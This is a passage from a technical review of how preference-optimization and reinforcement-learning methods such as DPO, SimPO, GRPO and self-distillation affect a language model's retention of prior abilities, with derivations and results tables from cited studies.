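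The experiment supports measuring KL on prompts that exercise the skill at risk. This takes more computation. With the smallest model, the first training step took 323 seconds with CoKL and 205 seconds without a KL term. CoKL also needs a way to check correctness automatically, which is available for mathematics and much code but not for skills such as writing in a particular tone. For those skills, developers could still use forward KL on stored responses, though this might preserve some bad responses.

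## Direct preference optimization: its reference term, added likelihood terms and data selection

DPO has the same theoretical objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but training never computes a KL divergence. DPO uses the reference model only in a loss on pairs of responses, which keeps the trained model close to the reference less reliably than a computed KL penalty does.

### From the KL optimum to a loss on pairs

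Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimal policy derived in the previous section, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference in reward:

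P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z and the term β ln Z cancels. This makes the method practical, because computing Z would require summing over every possible response.

What remains is the margin, which is how much more the policy has raised the chosen response than the rejected one, relative to the reference model:

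m = ln(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)).

The DPO loss for one pair is −ln σ(βm), so β only multiplies the margin m. If raters prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, the average loss is lowest when βm = 1. The best margin is then 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1. A lower β thus allows a larger departure from the reference model, as it does in reinforcement learning.

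That result depends on having many judgments of the same pair. If a dataset contains only one judgment per pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as m grows, and no finite margin is best at any β. (Conflicting judgments on similar pairs can still limit the margin.)

### How β slows learning

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(−βm) [∇ ln π(y_w) − ∇ ln π(y_l)].

Gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates these effects into a positive and a negative component, both weighted by σ(−βm). This weight is 0.5 when the policy matches the reference model and shrinks as the margin m grows.

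| Margin m | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.007 | under 10⁻¹⁰ |

Once a pair's margin reaches 10, it has almost no further influence at β = 0.5 but keeps more than half its initial weight at β = 0.1. The gradient is also multiplied by β, which makes early updates larger when β is high, but common optimizers such as Adam rescale updates and cancel much of that effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the margin-based weighting could make the model degenerate.

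### Why this restrains the model less than a KL penalty

A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model when it has moved too far. In DPO, the weight on a preference pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows, but the gradient for that pair always favors a larger margin.

The loss also covers only the responses in the dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, so the KL penalty applies to any strange responses it drifts towards. Standard DPO lacks this check because it generates no responses during training.

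Even for the two responses in a pair, the loss constrains only the difference between their changes in log-probability. As Lambert notes, it falls whenever the chosen response's change exceeds the rejected one's. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 1%. Training could raise the chosen response to 50% and leave the rejected one at 1%, or it could lower the chosen response to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.01%. Both outcomes have a margin of ln 50, or 3.9, and therefore the same loss. In the second, about 1.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not determine which ones.

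This happens in real training. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* that the chosen responses became less probable during plain DPO on mathematics problems, even as the margin grew. One likely reason is that the two responses in a pair often share much of their text, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. The researchers also found that supervised training on the chosen responses alone raised the probability of the rejected responses almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

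Falling probabilities are not always harmful. In *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO made both the preferred and rejected responses less probable, yet the model's performance improved. The researchers still added a term to counteract the fall because they thought rapid changes in the output distribution might be unstable.

### Adding a likelihood term

The usual remedy is to add ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. Pang and colleagues use the loss

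−ln σ(βm) − λ ln π(y_w) / |y_w|,

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen response and λ is the weight of the added term. Lowering both responses together now has a cost.

The researchers tested it on Llama-2-70B-chat with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The results after one round, with β = 0.1 and λ = 1, were as follows.

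| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% |
| Supervised training on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| Supervised training, then plain DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

The combined loss worked better than either of its parts alone, and doing supervised training first did not match the benefit of the added term. Three more rounds, each using new solutions from the latest model, raised accuracy to 81.6%. Because GSM8K was the skill being taught, the experiment shows that a likelihood term can help a model learn from pairs, but it does not measure whether the term protects other abilities.

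*SimPO* (2024) compared nine preference losses on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models, using general preference data. Almost every method lowered GSM8K accuracy in at least one setting. The exception was ORPO, which combines supervised training on the chosen response with a preference term. The researchers attribute its stability largely to the supervised part. They also cite Pal and colleagues, who found that adding a likelihood term to DPO preserved mathematical performance. Mathematics pairs may be especially vulnerable because a single token can separate a right answer from a wrong one.

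ORPO's result is limited evidence that adding a likelihood term preserves mathematical ability. Three of the other losses in the comparison, RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, also contain a likelihood term, but the researchers credit only ORPO with this effect. ORPO also improved alignment less than DPO did. On AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the Llama 3 Instruct model won 26.0% of comparisons before this training, 28.5% after ORPO and 40.3% after DPO (all adjusted for response length). ORPO may have kept more mathematical ability partly because it changed the model less.

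### Dropping the reference model

SimPO, the method that *SimPO* introduces, removes the reference model altogether. Its loss is

−ln σ(β ln π(y_w) / |y_w| − β ln π(y_l) / |y_l| − δ),

where δ is a target for how far the chosen response should lead. Dividing by length stops the loss from favoring responses for their number of tokens. Here β only scales the difference between the two responses, and a higher value does not keep the model closer to an earlier one.

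One motive for removing the reference model was to save memory and computation. Another was that DPO rewards improvement relative to that model, which can still leave the chosen response less probable than the rejected one. After DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

SimPO had higher length-adjusted win rates than DPO in all four of the paper's settings. The "base" models had only brief instruction training before preference fine-tuning, while the "instruct" models were the versions their developers had released.

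| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

The two methods had broadly similar effects on existing abilities. Models trained with either one lost little on MMLU. Preference training generally improved scores on commonsense reasoning and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Mathematics was the weak point, and SimPO sometimes only matched DPO there or did worse. The preference data mostly concerned helpfulness, and the researchers left safety to future work.

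*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* reports that SimPO stayed close to the starting model in KL divergence despite having no KL penalty. It attributes this to small learning rates, varied preference data and the general robustness of language models. If that is right, the reference term in DPO may contribute less to retaining capabilities than DPO's theory suggests, and cautious training settings may contribute more. Comparing DPO with SimPO cannot settle this, because the two methods also differ in how they treat length and in the target margin.

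SimPO's advantage in win rate may also depend on tuning. The SimPO researchers searched for the best learning rate for each method. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) trained four newer Qwen and Llama models with the same learning rate for every method. SimPO scored below DPO on three of them and 0.2 points above it on the fourth.

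### Limiting the change in each response

Some losses keep the reference model but give training a definite stopping point. IPO penalizes the squared distance between m and a fixed target, so it penalizes a margin above the target as much as one equally far below it. In the SimPO comparison, IPO's length-adjusted win rates were below DPO's in all four settings.

Takahashi and colleagues instead limit how much training can raise the probability of a preferred response. Their loss, RDRO, raises the probability until it reaches 1/a times its value under the reference model, and lowers it if it goes beyond that. Here a is the assumed share of the reference model's responses that people would prefer. At a = 0.39, the limit is about 2.6 times the reference model's probability. RDRO learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, so it does not need pairs.

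The researchers compared RDRO with KTO and DDRO, two other losses for individually labelled responses, on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. With Llama 3 8B and one dataset, the model scored 70.1% after RDRO, 61.5% after DDRO and 19.0% after KTO. With a second dataset, all three scored between 66.8% and 69.9%. KTO's loss also contains a reference model, but this did not prevent the collapse on the first dataset. A drop that large may reflect broken answer formats more than lost reasoning. The researchers did not test DPO, so the results do not show whether a limit of this kind would improve on it.

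### DPO and PPO on the same data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO, which uses a measured KL penalty. Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-trained version of Llama 2, was trained on five preference datasets. DPO learned from the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. Each cell below gives the DPO score, then the PPO score.

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
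|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| StackExchange | 47.8 / 47.8 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 / 49.2 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 / 48.6 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 |
| Nectar | 45.8 / 51.2 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 / 52.0 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 |

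PPO never reduced reasoning or coding below the starting model's score, while DPO reduced coding on three of the five datasets, by as much as 6.1 points. Factual knowledge barely changed under either method. On average, PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, but that gap comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic responses.

PPO may retain capabilities better than DPO partly because it learns less. On Nectar, DPO lost 6.1 points on coding but gained 11.5 on truthfulness, while PPO gained 0.5 on coding and 3.5 on truthfulness. These results could be two points on the same trade-off curve. The UltraFeedback results are better evidence for PPO, which scored higher than DPO on reasoning, coding and truthfulness. But PPO-trained models were far more likely to work through problems step by step, so some of the difference in reasoning could come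 from this change in how they answer rather than from better retention.

The pattern was less clear with Llama 3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback. The reasoning score fell from 58.6 to 56.2 under DPO and to 57.0 under PPO with a reward model of the same size. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 60.8, but adding mathematics and coding prompts to that training dropped it to 40.6. A measured KL penalty did not prevent that loss.

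The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, coding scores after DPO ranged from 37.7 to 46.6, and half of the runs ended below the starting model. Training on Chatbot Arena data from 2024 lowered the safety score to 58.1.

### Selecting preference pairs

Simply choosing more general data does not seem to be enough. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal training data with general data from the Tülu 3 project, forgetting improved on some abilities and worsened on others, including the refusal of unsafe requests. (These results average DPO with instruction training.)

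BALIGN, the method in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026), gives each preference pair three risk scores and trains on the pairs with the lowest total.

The first score uses the reference margin, which is the chosen response's average log-probability per token under the reference model minus the rejected response's. A large positive value means the reference model already favors the chosen response, so training on the pair changes the weights while teaching little. A large negative value means training must overturn a strong preference for the rejected response. Both count as risky, but for Llama the researchers weight positive values three times as heavily as negative ones.

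The second score is the difference in length. If r_w and r_l are the average changes in log-probability per token for the two responses, the DPO margin splits into

m = (average of r_w and r_l) × (difference in length) + (r_w − r_l) × (average length).

Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The margin is then 2, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

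The third score uses TF-IDF, which gives rarer words more weight, to measure how much the pair's vocabulary overlaps with that of general benchmark questions. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs with little overlap affect different parts of the model and so interfere less with existing skills.

To test each score separately, they split HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, into five equal groups by that score and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. Each cell below gives the points lost on general benchmarks, followed by the points gained on alignment.

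| Risk group | Reference margin | Length difference | Vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The reference margin is the most useful warning sign of forgetting. The riskiest fifth of pairs by this measure caused by far the most forgetting and improved alignment about half as much as the others. Vocabulary overlap did not predict forgetting, which counts against the interference explanation, but it did predict how much alignment the model gained. The method also needs vocabulary overlap, because without it the selected helpfulness data improved Llama by only 2.39 points, compared with 4.61 for the full method and 3.16 for a random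 selection of the same size.

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, added the scores together, and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. For Qwen, they gave the vocabulary score double weight. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from about 43,000 pairs for each. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks in knowledge, instruction following, science questions, coding and mathematics. The table again gives points lost, then points gained.

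| Training data | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.18 / 5.64 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
| BALIGN, 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

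BALIGN lost the least general ability in every column and gained more alignment than training on all the pairs. However, most of its reduction in forgetting came from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the pairs achieved 97% of that reduction for Llama on harmlessness, 73% for Llama on helpfulness and about 60% in both Qwen experiments. In the Llama harmlessness test, BALIGN led random selection by only 0.15 points, doing better on mathematics but worse on instruction following and science questions. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, so a gap this small could be noise.

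The stronger case for selection is that it improved alignment by 1.5 to 4.9 points more than random data did. Using a small dataset also does not by itself prevent forgetting. Selective DPO, an earlier method that keeps the pairs with the lowest validation loss, used 5% of the data on Llama and caused almost as much forgetting as the full dataset. Pairs that are easy to learn may often be ones where the model already favored the chosen response, and BALIGN would avoid those pairs.

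The loss of ability after training on all the pairs may be unusually large because the training was aggressive. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for three passes through the data, or about 1,000 updates, compared with about 50 for each 5% subset. The SimPO paper used rates 5 to 17 times lower and a single pass. Training on all the pairs with a lower rate and fewer passes might have preserved much of the lost ability, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

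The study varied β from 0.01 to 0.5. Lower values generally favored alignment and higher values favored retention, as the theory predicts. BALIGN gave a better trade-off than the rival selection methods across the range. This is more convincing than a comparison at one setting, although every comparison uses the same measure of alignment.

That measure is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher total log-probability than the rejected one. For Llama on harmlessness, BALIGN raised it from 45.25% to 56.07%, so the trained model still ranked the rejected response higher in about 44% of pairs. Total log-probability also tends to be higher for shorter responses, whatever their quality. Kim and colleagues did not have people or an AI judge assess the models' responses, so it is unclear whether training on the selected 5% made the models behave more safely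 or helpfully than training on the full dataset did.

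## Why training on the model's own samples forgets less

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just produced. In supervised training, it usually learns from responses that people or other models wrote. Several studies have found that on-policy training preserves more of a model's old abilities, even without a KL penalty. Most of these studies rewarded answers that a program could check, so the finding may not carry over to rewards learned from human preferences.

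### Reweighting compared with imitation

Suppose a prompt has one wrong response, A, and three correct ones, B, C and D.

| | A | B | C | D | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| After reweighting | 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| After imitating D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.61 |

On-policy training samples responses from the model and reinforces the correct ones. Ideally, this removes the incorrect response, A, and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Supervised training on D moves all the probability to a response the model would almost never have given. Both methods produce a model that always answers correctly, but supervised training moves it more than six times as far from where it started.

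No fully correct policy is closer to the starting model than the reweighted one. If π₀(S) is the starting model's total probability of giving a correct response, any policy π that gives only correct responses satisfies

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π₀ given a correct response) − ln π₀(S).

The last term is constant and equals 0.69 in this example. The term before it is zero only when π keeps the starting model's relative odds among correct responses.

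*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses this result to analyse reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. Each update in effect keeps only the current model's correct responses and moves the model towards the distribution of those responses. The paper proves that repeating this leads to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. The proof assumes a family of policies that neural networks do not generally form, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee the outcome.

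### The RL's Razor experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL term. They trained others on demonstrations for the same prompts. DeepSeek R1 generated the demonstrations for mathematics, and GPT-4o generated those for chemistry. They measured prior abilities on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval (instruction following) and HumanEval (coding).

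The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted benchmark scores against accuracy on the new task for each method. With GRPO, benchmark scores stayed nearly flat as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised training, benchmark scores fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses. Because the comparison covers many settings, it is unlikely that GRPO did better only because of a cautious learning rate.

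To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed hundreds of training runs, so they built a much smaller test. A three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. It labeled a digit by answering with any digit of the same parity, so each image had several correct answers. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

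On the digit task, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(π₀‖π), whichever method had trained the network. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96 on this task and 0.71 in the language models. Other measures fit the digit results less well. The best measure of weight change had an R² of only 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activations had an R² of 0.55.

This is forward KL, which compares the two distributions in the opposite order from the usual penalty. Reverse KL did almost as well in the digit test, at 0.93, so the order probably matters less than measuring the model's outputs instead of its weights.

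### KL-minimal labels and negative examples

KL and forgetting could be correlated only because longer or more aggressive training increases both. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the labels directly, calculating for each digit image the correct labels that would move the network least (the reweighted row of the table above). Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this setting, forgetting therefore depended more on the answers the model was trained to give than on the training algorithm.

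Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in making incorrect responses less probable. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task.

| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | Supervised training | SimPO |

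1–0 REINFORCE samples responses from the model and trains only on the correct ones. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like supervised training. The difference therefore seems to come from the source of the responses rather than the use of negative examples.

SimPO is a preference-training loss, so this result suggests that preference training on other models' responses may lose the advantage. But training on a fixed dataset does not always cause severe forgetting. In the *CapTrack* experiments described earlier, DPO generated no responses during training, yet it caused far less forgetting than instruction training.

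### How mode-seeking training can preserve old behavior

Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training, which is surprising given their objectives. Supervised training minimizes forward KL, which heavily penalizes missing any mode (cluster of probable responses) in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, which allows the model to settle on one mode and abandon others, so it seems like it should forget more.

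Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retaining by Doing* that whether training on the model's own samples reduces forgetting depends on how many modes the model starts with. They simulated a target with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, and measured how much the model's curve overlapped with each.

A model with only one mode has to move it away from the old task to fit the new one. Raising its overlap with the new task by 0.9 reduced its overlap with the old task by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had a second mode, reverse KL moved that mode to the new task and left the old one largely intact. Forward KL reduced the old overlap by 0.12 because it also took probability from the old mode to cover the new data. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the second mode started further from the new task. Language models have many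 modes, so the two-mode case is probably the closer match.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, give an exact version of this argument. The ideal model gives old behavior a share α of its probability and new behavior the rest. Suppose the actual model gives old behavior a share w, already represents both behaviors perfectly, and the two do not overlap. The loss for supervised training on new data alone is then

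−ln(1 − w).

This is 1.39 at w = 0.75, 0.29 at w = 0.25 and zero at w = 0. Training therefore removes the old behavior entirely, even though the model represented it perfectly. The reverse KL to the ideal mixture is instead

w ln(w/α) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − α)),

which is lowest at w = α. The paper also shows that reverse KL barely disturbs an already correct old behavior if the new one is different enough. For two bell curves of equal width, δ standard deviations apart, the bound on this disturbance contains the factor e^(−δ²/8). The factor is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

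Much of this contrast comes from the choice of targets. The reverse-KL target already contains the old behavior, while the supervised target contains only the new one. If 30% of the supervised data showed the old behavior, the best w would be 0.3. A KL penalty supplies a target that includes old behavior, because its optimum is a reweighted reference model. But the GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* had no KL penalty, so the theorem does not directly explain them. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that TTT-Discover, another on-policy method, can lose the old behavior completely if its KL penalty is too weak.

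On-policy sampling can also miss an old behavior that has become rare. If that behavior appears in 1% of the model's responses, a batch of 64 samples will contain none of it about 53% of the time.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers an explanation that does not assume the target contains the old behavior. In its simple classifier, supervised training causes forgetting even when every demonstration is correct, because the classifier also learns the demonstrations' style, which shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers. Rewarding correctness alone does not favor one correct style over another. The analysis covers only single-token outputs and a linear model.

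### How fresh the samples need to be

Chen and colleagues also tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Supervised training used correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The other tasks, used to measure forgetting, included mathematics and two safety tests. Each cell gives the points gained on the target task, then the average points lost on the other tasks, where a negative loss is an improvement.

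| Model and method | Countdown | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
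| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

Unlike GRPO, REINFORCE doesn't score each response against others to the same prompt. It often learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so the scoring probably isn't what preserves old abilities. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

Conversational quality followed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B began with a 41.6% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Its win rate fell to 11.6% after supervised training on MMLU and to zero after supervised training on Countdown. After GRPO, it was 41.2% for the model trained on MMLU and 42.0% for the one trained on Countdown. The win rate of zero is probably because the model had started answering everything in the format of the Countdown puzzle.

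Training on the model's own responses was not enough to prevent forgetting when the researchers collected them only once. In Self-SFT, they sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model and trained it on the correct ones. Llama 3.2 1B trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after supervised training on a larger model's responses and 0.3 after GRPO.

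The forgetting after Self-SFT is puzzling, because correct samples from the starting model approximate the KL-minimal labels that worked well in the digit test. One likely reason is that a model can memorize a few fixed responses per prompt and move far from the distribution they came from. The KL from the starting model was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the target task, even with more passes through the data.

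Iterative-SFT generates new responses from the model at the start of each pass through the training data. In tests on two Qwen models, it matched or exceeded supervised training's accuracy on the target task while causing little or no forgetting. It samples far less often than reinforcement learning, but still needs a way to identify correct responses. *TMS* (2026) likewise attributes forgetting to training a changing model on fixed responses, and approximates on-policy data without using rewards.

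### Self-distillation and on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model would have given to each token. This provides on-policy training without a reward, but it needs a suitable teacher.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model in both roles. The teacher sees the prompt x and an expert demonstration c, while the student sees only the prompt. The student's loss is

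KL(π(y | x)‖π(y | x, c)).

Minimizing this loss is equivalent to rewarding responses that the demonstration makes more probable. The researchers call the method self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. (In practice, they found that using forward KL at each token worked better.)

The method needs a teacher that is both accurate and close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of problems without demonstrations and 100% with them. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after supervised training.

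Across three tasks, SDFT learned more than supervised training and was the only method tested that did so without a significant loss of prior abilities. Distilling from the original model on general prompts after supervised training restored only part of what the model had lost.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised training and four times as long. It did worse than supervised training on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at learning from examples in its prompt, but 4 points better at 7 billion parameters and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also did not work well for making large changes to how a model responds, such as teaching it to reason step by step. This could limit its use when preference data favor a very different style.

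Evidence conflicts on self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a related method in which the teacher sees feedback or a solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reports that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on coding. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the reverse when they trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn.

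In the experiment, SDPO with a frozen teacher initially raised mathematics accuracy from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. By the end of the training sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version whose teacher tracked the student more closely collapsed to near zero after the third stage. GRPO ended with higher scores than the starting model in every category.

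GRPO gives each response a single score, while distillation gives the student a target for every token. Wang and colleagues argue that per-token targets let the student copy the teacher's errors and formatting habits, which then pass back to the teacher if it is updated to track the student. Both methods use on-policy data, so on-policy data alone is not enough to prevent forgetting.

### When drift on the new task is a poor guide

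Chen and colleagues later found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. The correlation in their experiments was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting on each task, but of the two supervised methods, the one with lower KL did not reliably forget less.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Higher KL came with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. Neither finding is firm, because there were only six results for each combination of model and task.

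In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found severe forgetting when they used standard reinforcement learning to train vision-language models on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They suggest that forgetting looked milder in earlier tests because those tests used old datasets that the models may have seen in pretraining. GRPO's usual KL penalty did not prevent this forgetting, and it slowed learning.

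Their explanation is that KL on the new task is informative about old tasks only when the two are similar. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

B √(H × D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens and D is the average KL per token on the old task's prompts. The guarantee is loose. With rewards from 0 to 1 and responses of up to 200 tokens, a D of 0.001 still allows a loss of 0.32. But it supports measuring KL on the abilities at risk, as the CoKL experiment did.

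Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting in released models after supervised training and after reinforcement learning. Their comparison was not controlled, but it suggests that other choices in a full training pipeline can outweigh the advantage of on-policy data.

### Evidence from learned rewards

The theory behind *RL's Razor* relies on many responses being equally good, but a reward model rarely gives exact ties. If it scores D just above B and C in the four-response example, the best policy without a KL penalty always produces D, the same result as imitation. On-policy training might stop long before that point, but the reward would do nothing to preserve the other responses.

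In the CoKL experiment, the smallest model lost almost all of its mathematical ability after on-policy chat training with a learned reward and no KL term. The experiment had no supervised run for comparison, so on-policy training may still have been less harmful than supervised training. The *CapTrack* trials give some support for this, since reinforcement learning with a learned reward caused much less forgetting than instruction training, though no less than DPO.

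Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared supervised training and reinforcement learning more closely by teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with each method on the same safety dataset, STAR-1, using existing reward models for the reinforcement learning. Supervised training made the model much safer and kept its score on a mathematics competition about the same, but noticeably reduced its score on graduate-level science questions. Reinforcement learning improved both safety and the mathematics score. However, the reinforcement learning also used a KL penalty on each token and limited the size of each update, so the result does not isolate the effect of on-policy data.

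Safety training may not need new samples at every step. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing harmful requests, collects its responses and trains the model on them offline. This made a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model safer than GRPO did, with comparable reasoning. The approach came close to on-policy self-distillation on both measures and took much less time than either method.

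## Mixing pretraining text into preference training

Most of the methods so far restrain a model only on the prompts in its new training data. Developers can also keep training the model on ordinary text during preference fine-tuning, so that skills missing from those prompts still get some training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of preference-trained GPT-3 models. Adding the ordinary text restored most of the lost benchmark scores with little change in human preference, but some of the gain in truthfulness was lost.

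### The PPO-ptx objective

The method, PPO-ptx, maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] + γ E[ln π(z)].

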